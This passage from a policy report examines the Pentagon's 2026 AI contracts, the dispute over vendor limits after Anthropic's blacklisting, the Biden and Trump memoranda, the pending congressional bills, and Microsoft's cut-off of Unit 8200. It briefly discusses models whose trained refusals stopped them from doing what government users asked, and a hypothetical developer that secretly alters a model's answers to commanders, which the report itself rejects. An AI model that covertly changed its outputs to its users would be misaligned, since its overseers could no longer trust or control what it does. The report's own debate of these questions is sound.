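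| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Announced 1 May | None known | Not known |

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before Anthropic's deadline had passed, which strengthened Hegseth's claim that other vendors would not object. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and the more sensitive Level 7.

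These companies sell different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large clouds, and a cloud provider may be able to see or stop uses that the model's developer cannot. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, which the Pentagon could run without any filter controlled by Nvidia. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model.

Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full terms by 20 July, including whether all eight companies had the same language and whether any had received narrower terms than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. That last question is fair, given OpenAI's March additions. Warren also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

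In September The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The documents on Google and xAI contain no section on system oversight like OpenAI's. That is weak evidence that the two companies' agreements lack one, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. The documents show that all four developers with 2025 contracts promised to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

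### Staff letters and resignations

At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the February agreement, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman reopened the contract within days. The protest as a whole led to the clause on purchased data, but the staff were part of a much wider backlash, so their own effect is hard to isolate.

More than 560 Google employees published a letter on 27 April urging Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified military work. Google signed the agreement the same day. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with more than 4,000 for the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its restrictions "aspirational language". Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

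In 2026, Google's managers could excuse signing by presenting refusal as a serious legal and business risk, which they could not do during Maven. Their competitors had accepted the same standard, and the government had just blacklisted the one company that refused.

Secrecy probably helped them as well. OpenAI published part of its contract, and within a weekend critics had identified wording that was missing. Google did not announce the negotiations to its staff, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know the agreement existed. The researcher hoped employees could at least use their remaining leverage to get more transparency from the company.

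## The objection that suppliers should not veto lawful government uses

Most of the companies that signed with the Pentagon let it decide which lawful uses to make of their models. Many officials and commentators think a democracy should work this way. They argue that a company should not have what critics call a vendor veto, the power to forbid something an elected government may lawfully do.

Pete Hegseth made this objection when he blacklisted Anthropic, writing that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company", as Fox News reported. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which is not a party to the lawsuit, made the case in the only friend-of-the-court brief supporting the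 government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that control of operations "can't rest with a private permission structure".

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Elected officials, and people who answer to them, should decide how the state uses force and gathers intelligence.
2. Nobody elects a supplier's executives, and voters cannot remove them.
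3. A supplier whose product is embedded in military systems can affect operations by restricting its use.
4. Such a supplier should therefore not restrict any use that the law allows.

This argument is powerful because it applies to any restriction. Anyone who wants suppliers to set limits has to accept that some will set limits they dislike. People who like Anthropic's limits may trust its executives, but another supplier with a large business in China could forbid the Pentagon to use its model in defending Taiwan. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had no doubt that Anthropic was a "good corporate citizen", but he noted that it also restricts uses involving election denial and misinformation, according to Courthouse News.

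### Whether the Pentagon speaks for the voters

Few people dispute that elected officials should control the armed forces, but the Pentagon's demands do not always reflect decisions by Congress. For example, Congress has never voted to let the Pentagon use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. Such profiling may be lawful only because Congress has not legislated on it, so a supplier that forbids it is resisting the executive branch rather than a statute.

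After September 2001, the National Security Agency collected phone records without court orders. According to later press reports, Qwest, a phone company, refused to hand over its customers' records because its lawyers doubted the request was legal, while other companies cooperated. Congress had not approved the collection, which weakens the complaint officials could have made that an unelected executive was obstructing the president in an emergency.

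Civil-liberties groups made related points in the Anthropic cases. ACLU and CDT (2026), a brief by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, called Anthropic's advocacy of strict limits on government AI "critical". FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the libertarian Cato Institute joined, cites the Senate's 1976 inquiry into intelligence abuses and a newspaper report of a large CIA operation against antiwar activists, abuses that took place under elected presidents.

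This reply is limited, because Congress has not forbidden the disputed uses either, and it gives the executive wide discretion so that it does not have to vote on each one. A gap in the law is mainly a reason for Congress to legislate. Still, Congress remains free to legislate after a company restricts a use, and it might not be if the government had used AI to watch and intimidate legislators.

### Whether refusing is the same as governing

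Nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's commercial interests may differ from the public's. But when Anthropic declines to help with surveillance, it is deciding what its own products and staff will do. Free societies let unelected people make many such decisions, such as doctors who refuse to take part in executions. Members of the Society for the Rule of Law, a group of conservative lawyers, joined a brief arguing that Anthropic may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them.

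Private refusals can still obstruct a policy that voters support. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer barred the use of its products in lethal injections, which were legal in many American states. Some states switched to other drugs or other methods, such as nitrogen gas. In 2018 another manufacturer, Alvogen, persuaded a Nevada judge to block the use of its sedative in an execution planned for that evening. Supporters of the death penalty could fairly say that a company had interfered with a lawful state decision.

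But preventing such vetoes would require a rule that anyone who makes something useful to the government must let it use the product for any lawful purpose. That would be a large change in a market economy. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a brief from a free-market group, contrasted the American system with China's "military-civil fusion", through which the state moves commercial technology into military operations. The group thought punishing Anthropic threatened a US advantage over China.

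### Whether a supplier's limits control operations

A supplier that declines a sale does not veto anything if others will sell. The Pentagon soon replaced Claude for most of its classified work, so officials could try to use another model for whatever Anthropic refused to support.

This is a good answer to the charge of a veto, but defenders of supplier limits who rely on it cannot also claim that the limits hold the government back. If another company will do the surveillance, Anthropic's refusal barely hinders the government and protects few people. The refusal protects many people only if no other company will do it, and then it really is something like a veto.

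They can make the more modest claim that a refusal causes delay and draws public attention. OpenAI added its clause on purchased data only after the dispute with Anthropic had led critics to examine OpenAI's own contract. A supplier can thus influence the outcome without controlling it.

AFPI's complaint is narrower than that of some officials. Thayer accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This would be a serious charge against a supplier that added restrictions after the military had come to depend on it. But Anthropic's two limits applied from the beginning, and the Pentagon accepted them before asking for new terms.

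Agencies also routinely accept suppliers' terms, partly because Congress wants them to. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) points out that since 1994 the law has required agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. Agencies normally buy these products on commercial terms, adding only clauses that the law requires or that fit ordinary commercial practice. An official who accepts a supplier's standard terms is therefore following a policy set by elected legislators.

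However, most of those terms cover things like copying or the number of users, not whom the government may watch or attack. Some software licences do mention dangerous uses. Sun Microsystems, for example, long licensed its Java software with a statement that it was not designed for running nuclear facilities. But such a statement mainly protects the seller from liability, and Anthropic wanted a prohibition. The 1994 policy shows that supplier terms are normal, but not that the Pentagon has to accept Anthropic's restriction.

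### The comparison with arms makers

A common version of the objection compares AI with conventional weapons. Lockheed Martin sells fighter aircraft to the Air Force without telling it which targets to bomb, so it seems odd for a company that makes language models to demand more control over how the government uses them.

But when arms makers decide what to build, they make moral and commercial choices about how the military fights. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped producing them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The military could still lawfully use these weapons because the United States had not joined the treaty that bans them. The government did not treat Textron as a security risk.

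A developer of general-purpose AI cannot avoid a use it objects to by declining to make the product, as a company can with a cluster bomb, which has one obvious use. Claude can summarise maintenance manuals and can also sort protesters into lists, and Anthropic cannot build the first ability without much of the second. A usage restriction lets Anthropic sell the model for work on the manuals but not for surveillance. Without such restrictions, a developer with one serious objection might have to stay out of military work altogether, which would also be worse for the Pentagon.

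The comparison with arms makers is more persuasive against rules about particular operations. No arms maker approves each strike that uses its weapons. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve each strike that used Claude.

### What the maker knows

Anthropic also based its case partly on its knowledge of Claude's faults. In its usage policy, the company says its restrictions cover uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". The Internet Governance Project argues that AI companies know more than governments do about their own systems' risks and are often quicker to set limits. It warns of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's judgement, and notes that police who relied too heavily on facial recognition have arrested the wrong people.

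A maker's knowledge of its model's faults is a good reason for the Pentagon to listen to it and a weaker reason to let it decide. Anthropic knows how Claude fails in tests, but the decision to use a flawed model also depends on what will happen without one. A commander knows that, and he may reasonably accept the flaws to stop a missile. Anthropic's expertise also doesn't support a limit on using the model to concentrate power, and that limit matters more as the model's faults disappear.

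### Choosing, compelling and punishing

People who object to a vendor veto often treat three claims as one when a supplier refuses the government's terms: that the government may choose another supplier, that it may compel this one to cooperate, and that it may punish this one for refusing. The case for democratic control supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Almost everyone agrees that the government may choose another supplier. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation accepts that declining to contract with a company that cannot meet the government's terms does not violate free speech. Anthropic did not dispute this. Officials who answer to voters should not have to buy a product on terms they reject, and in most cases being free to choose another supplier gives them everything this argument says they should have.

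**Compelling a supplier** is a much bigger step. Hegseth threatened to do this in February under the Defense Production Act. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that the Constitution would protect Anthropic from having to build a new Claude that would carry out mass surveillance. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. FIRE similarly considers Claude's safeguards a form of expression, because people at Anthropic shaped what the model says and what it refuses.

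How well this argument works depends on what the government asks for. If it only wants Anthropic to delete a sentence from a contract, nobody has to build or express anything new. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the company could not currently build its ban on autonomous warfare into the model, which suggests that an order to lift the ban might not require retraining. But the D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic trains Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". A model with that training might resist a surveillance task even after the contract allowed it, in which case the government would need Anthropic to change the model.

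Courts have not settled how far the government can go in compelling companies to help it. In 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case when someone else unlocked the phone. Democracies do compel people in emergencies, most obviously through conscription, but legislatures set the terms. Even a strong duty to serve can leave room for some refusals, since American law exempts conscientious objectors from combat.

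**Punishing a supplier** requires a further argument, because a government that can buy elsewhere can stay in charge without punishing anyone. Most of the friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic focused on this point. Gibson Dunn (2026) describes a brief for 149 former judges, who argued that national security does not exempt the government from ordinary judicial review. Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon's power over its supply chain "deserves serious respect", but argued that Congress had defined the risk in technical terms. A group of investors and a business association argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers, according to Norton Law (2026). University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed for Understanding AI* (2026) reported that Rozenshtein, a law professor who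 filed his own brief for Anthropic, thought Congress had meant Section 3252 for foreign companies.

Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials also supported Anthropic in briefs. Their support carries some weight, because many of them once held the authority that Hegseth says he was defending. But someone can oppose the blacklisting and still think a supplier should not restrict lawful uses, so these briefs are better evidence against the blacklisting than for Anthropic's limits.

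It is not always clear whether the government is choosing a supplier or punishing one. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld in September also keeps Claude out of work that other contractors do for the Pentagon. The government can defend this as a choice about its whole supply chain, since a contractor's product might be subject to Anthropic's restrictions. That defense makes sense for a targeting system that runs on Claude, but much less for ordinary software that a contractor wrote with Claude's help, because Anthropic has no say over what the finished code does. Yet TechNet wrote that contractors must ask whether Claude is "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract".

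A government can also cancel a contract to punish the supplier. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin asked the lawyer for the government whether it could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer. A government with that power could use purchasing to silence critics, and voters would then have less of the information they need to hold it to account.

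Punishing Anthropic affects other companies too. Lin inferred that officials wanted to make an example of it to deter other AI developers and defence contractors. TechNet's brief warned that technology companies might reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. After the September ruling, CCIA, a trade association that had joined the brief, complained of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If enough suppliers leave, the Pentagon will depend more heavily on those that remain.

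### One dominant supplier

The objection is much stronger when the government has no other supplier. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to the coast of Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with drone boats. He said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to, so his decision shaped the operation.

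Anthropic briefly had a similar position on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude was the only authorised model until early 2026. This was largely because the Pentagon had not yet authorised others, which it did within months. But if an AI developer had a lasting monopoly, legislators could require it to serve everyone on fair terms, as they often do with monopolies such as electricity companies. They could also write limits on surveillance into the same law, so that the public would not have to rely on the company for that protection.

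### Dependence in wartime

Even a government with other suppliers may not be able to switch immediately. The Internet Governance Project reports that the Pentagon used Claude in its attack on Iran on 28 February, less than a day after Trump told agencies to stop using it. A supplier that withdrew its model during such an operation could get soldiers killed.

This is a good reason to forbid sudden withdrawals. A contract could require a supplier to keep serving the military for several months after either side ends the agreement, and to add no new restrictions during that time. Amodei promised a smooth transition in his February statement, and Anthropic could not switch off the delivered models anyway. A limit that both sides agreed to before the war is less dangerous, because commanders know about it and can use something else for the prohibited task.

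### Limits inside the model

An official who thinks a contractual limit is wrong can ignore it in an emergency and argue about the breach afterwards, so the limit is not literally a veto. He cannot ignore a trained refusal in the same way, because the model does not do the task. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to this, noting that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

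Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao were also troubled by how unpredictable these models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government. This is a reasonable concern for a weapon or a command system, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, said at the hearing she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" in Anthropic's conduct, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

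The case for keeping refusals out of a model is therefore strongest in combat, where a wrong refusal can kill and there is no time to find another tool. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, where an analyst whose model refuses to list protesters can usually wait while a supervisor reviews the request. The delay gives another person a chance to object.

### A government that is escaping its checks

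The argument assumes that officials answer to voters. If a government is using surveillance to avoid losing the next election, its orders no longer have the democratic authority that is supposed to override a supplier's objections. A supplier that obeyed them would help remove the accountability the argument is meant to protect.

It is hard to decide when this has happened. A company's executives may be partisan or simply wrong, and many voters suspect the worst of any government they oppose. If Anthropic could cut off an administration whenever it judged that democracy was in danger, it would have a great deal of political power.

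A narrow limit that applies to every administration avoids most of this problem. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans covered government customers under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and nobody at the company had to judge either president. Such a rule restricts an honest government fairly little, especially one that says it does not want mass surveillance. The rule should be public and should only withhold help, so that the company does not gain power of its own. A developer that secretly changed its model's answers to commanders would be steering the armed forces, and the objection to unelected executives would apply in full.

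## Limits set by the White House and Congress

Many people on both sides of the Anthropic dispute agree that public law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on government AI. Presidents have written most of the rules specific to military and intelligence AI, and a president can withdraw such rules without Congress. Joe Biden's administration published a list of forbidden uses in October 2024, and Donald Trump revoked it in June 2026. Several senators have proposed statutory limits, but Congress does not appear to have enacted any by early December.

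### Biden's list of forbidden uses

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, directed agencies to adopt AI for national security and ordered a framework to govern the risks. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited nine uses of AI.

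Under the framework, agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track anyone "based solely on" their use of rights such as free speech and assembly. They could not infer someone's political identity from biometric data alone, or let a model make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human involved in the actions needed to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of the bans went further than existing law, but some added little to it, such as the one on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech.

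A second list covered "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a national security threat. Before using AI for these, an agency had to assess the risks in writing, test the system in realistic conditions and arrange human oversight. It also had to report such uses to the president's national security adviser every year. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year at a time, but the framework provided no waiver for the nine bans.

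The analyst in the hypothetical case would probably have broken the first ban, because he picked people out for attending two demonstrations. He might have avoided this by claiming a second purpose, since the ban, like the CIA's guidelines, used the word "solely". The ban was also weaker against a larger programme. An agency that used bought data to profile everyone in a city could argue that the ban did not apply, because it would not be choosing anyone for having protested.

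The framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, and did not itself forbid weapons that fire without human approval. It separately required testing and oversight by trained people when AI was used to estimate civilian casualties before a strike.

Nobody could enforce the framework in court. It relied on officials inside each agency to investigate misuse, take anonymous complaints where appropriate, and report at least once a year, publicly where secrecy allowed. Agencies had until April 2025, three months after Biden left office, to start applying the high-impact safeguards.

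### Trump's rule on surveillance

Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) removed the nine bans by rescinding the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. The new memorandum's public text contains no comparable list of bans and no rule on nuclear weapons, though he also ordered a classified annex.

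NSPM-11 forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts this among several new restraints in the administration's AI policy, but it is weak because it mostly repeats existing prohibitions. If an agency's lawyers have cleared the use of purchased location data and a superior has approved the search, an analyst could use AI to compile a list of protesters, or a profile of every American, and neither would be unlawful or unauthorised.

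Trump's ban on using AI to "censor free speech," which appears in the same sentence, covers censorship whether or not it is lawful, while Biden's equivalent covered only unlawful suppression.

Both bans bind agencies, but a developer cannot rely on either in a dispute because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government. To stop the analyst, a developer still needs its own contract term, such as the clause on commercially acquired data that OpenAI added in March.

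Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the civil liberties language strong but its enforcement "thin", because Trump set up no dedicated oversight or reporting for it and left the duty to commanders and agency heads. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the assurances about constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

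### Trump's rule on suppliers

Trump was more demanding about the companies that supply the models. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. A company must also be unable to "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

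The rule addresses the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might switch off a model during an operation, but its effect on each developer depends on how that developer enforces its usage limits.

A limit that exists only in a contract may comply, because it does not give the vendor the capability to prevent anything. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a Claude model after delivering it, so its ban on mass surveillance gave it only a legal claim against the Pentagon. Even if the ban complied, that would not help Anthropic much, because Pete Hegseth had already told the Pentagon's buyers to reject such bans in his January memorandum.

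OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the rule. The company supplies its models only through the cloud and says it controls the classifiers, so on a plain reading it has the capability to prevent use. A contract could remove its right to interrupt service, but whoever runs the computers could still interrupt it. Taken literally, the rule would therefore move important models onto government-controlled machines, where a developer has little chance of detecting misuse. The Pentagon may well settle for a contractual promise instead, since it had agreed only a month earlier to use several cloud companies' services on classified networks.

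Trained refusals are a less clear case. An officer whose request is refused may think the refusal degrades the system. But the Pentagon tests each version before installing it, so it could approve a refusal that the developer had disclosed. Trump also wants systems to be "steerable", which he defines as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. He does not specify who should have that ability. If agencies decide that they should, a model whose refusals only its developer can remove might not qualify as steerable.

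Agencies can also reduce their dependence on any one developer. The White House told them to adapt open-source models, build their own where commercial ones are unsuitable, and bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

### Ending contracts

Agency heads must terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement includes subcontracts, so it would apply to a developer that supplies its model through Palantir.

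The government can normally end a contract for its own convenience, so the order adds little legal power. It mainly turns that option into an instruction. Trump also mentions termination for default, which is harsher because it treats the supplier as having failed to perform and can count against it in later bids.

Klare reads the order as a response to the Anthropic dispute and describes it as a mandate to end any AI programme with unauthorised corporate provisions. The order's text is narrower. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal is not enough, and a developer that states its limits before signing has arguably done nothing inconsistent with the policy. However, the agencies decide what counts as a pattern, and they might apply the term to a developer that insisted on the same limit in every negotiation.

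An agency may keep using such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, but the agency's head must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The exception would help an agency that badly wanted a particular model, as the National Security Agency apparently wanted Anthropic's Mythos. Biden's waivers, by contrast, released agencies from safeguards meant to protect the public.

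In principle, the order to terminate contracts also covers a company that repeatedly builds tools for unlawful surveillance. But the agency that would have to end the contract might be the one that asked for the tools.

### Rules still to come

The September deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 also applied to the classified annex and to a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The governance policy could restore some of what Trump revoked, because he told officials to include reporting requirements and to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Neither this policy nor the new directive appears to have become public by early December.

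Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that officials will turn the memorandum's main policies into contract requirements. Some developers may therefore learn what the rule on suppliers means when they receive a draft contract.

The accord that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September does not appear to limit government use either. The commitments that Reuters described in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) concern the companies' own conduct, such as forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, and would not stop an agency from profiling citizens.

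### The bills of 2026

Congress could pass limits that bind later presidents as well as this one. Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, according to Just Security, which called the bills one of the first serious attempts in Congress to set such safeguards.

The bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, comes closest to the limits Anthropic wanted. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to conduct domestic surveillance of Americans, deploy most fully autonomous weapons or launch nuclear weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. A bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would give a human commander the final say over anything an autonomous weapon does. It would also require records of how the military chose its targets, protect whistleblowers and prohibit some uses of AI in mass surveillance,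 according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.

In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed prohibiting three Pentagon uses of AI, including the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argued that some command decisions are "too consequential for machines to decide".

Any of these bans would narrow every "any lawful use" contract without OpenAI or Google having to renegotiate, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer lawful.

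Much would still depend on definitions. Just Security warned that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover systems that many voters would expect it to. Similarly, a ban on "domestic surveillance" might not cover the analysis of bought data unless the statute named such data, as OpenAI's contract does.

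### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a milder approach in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the AI provisions largely follow a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

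Under this text, a weapon that fires without human approval would remain legal. The Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the flexible standard already in Directive 3000.09. Commanders and operators would also have to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee made these phrases more concrete by requiring that operators can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system records how it selected its targets. An operator could therefore let a group of drones attack without approving each shot, as long as he could watch and stop them. He might have only seconds to prevent a mistaken shot.

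The committee's provisions would still improve on the current rules. They would write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary alone could no longer abolish it, and they would create a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". That could be difficult, because the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

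These rules deal better with malfunctions than with concentration of power. Manual control helps ensure that drones obey their commander, but it does not stop a handful of people from commanding a large force. The records might help investigators afterwards, if the people in charge still allowed an investigation.

The committee's only absolute ban is on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, according to Arms Control Today. The analyst could probably still make his list unless another law prohibited it.

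| Text | Profiling citizens from bought data | A weapon that fires without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 framework (revoked) | Forbidden if based "solely" on protected activity | Left to Directive 3000.09 |
| NSPM-11 (in force) | Allowed if lawful and authorised | Left to Directive 3000.09, with an order to update it |
| Senate committee's text | Probably allowed | Allowed if people can supervise and stop it |
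| Gillibrand's bill | Forbidden if it counts as domestic surveillance | Forbidden in most cases |
| Schiff's bill | Forbidden in some cases of mass surveillance | Forbidden, because a commander has the final say |

### The House version and the final bill

The House has passed a defence bill with less on AI weapons than the Senate's. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the original House draft would speed up the deployment of AI models and update policies on autonomous weapons, but failed to strengthen requirements for human control. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found a similar difference in the bills' general approach to defence technology, with the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid.

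In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include robust limits in the final text in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

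Just Security wrote in the summer that the final bill was increasingly likely to contain substantive rules on military AI, while Arms Control Today described the prospects for the Senate's provisions as uncertain. The two chambers have to agree on a single text before the president can sign it. If they drop the Senate's provisions, the main American rule on autonomous weapons will remain a directive that Hegseth can rewrite.

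## Microsoft, Unit 8200 and other cut-offs of state customers

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, from using some of its cloud and AI services, after journalists reported that the unit was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. This is the clearest known case of a technology company withdrawing service from a state body over surveillance. Microsoft enforced its rule against this use, but the unit had apparently already moved the recordings elsewhere.

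### What Unit 8200 stored

Unit 8200 does roughly the same work for Israel as the National Security Agency does for the United States. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, made the unit's relationship with Microsoft public on 6 August 2025. The journalists used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They reported that in late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

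Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, it began keeping the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, whether it suspected them or not. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Officers could play the calls back and analyse what people said.

The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a follow-up report by the Guardian carried in the Irish Examiner. The Guardian equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio. At that rate, the archive could have held about 140 million hours, or some 25 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the two territories.

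Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 had used the archive of calls to plan air strikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the archive for "the excuse". Others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by catching people who talked of carrying out attacks. All of these accounts may be true, because a record of everyone's calls will contain some real plots and something compromising about almost anyone.

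The Israeli military said it followed international law. It later added that Microsoft had not worked with it on "the storage or processing of data", which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft then found.

### Why Microsoft's first review found nothing

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli military business after complaints from employees and the public. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

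Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains the failure, since the calls were stored in Microsoft's own data centres. A bigger obstacle was Microsoft's promise not to open customers' files in this kind of investigation. The promise is valuable because hospitals and newspapers also keep files in the cloud, and they might leave if Microsoft read them whenever someone made an accusation. But it also means Microsoft's investigators can see how much a customer stores but not what the files contain. AI developers usually see even less on classified networks.

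The investigators therefore depended on what employees told them. The Guardian reported in August that Microsoft was concerned its staff in Israel had concealed key details of sensitive military projects. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes employees torn between the company and the Israeli military after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

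Some managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary may have known what Unit 8200 was storing. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the managers were not supposed to learn exactly what it was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft says it was unaware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

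### The second review and the cut-off

Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. Like the first review, this one did not include the ministry's files.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence concerned the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft presumably had much of it in May, but by August it knew which unit, country and kind of data to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access". Billing records can help test an accusation like this one but would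 rarely prompt it, because a large storage bill could have many innocent explanations.

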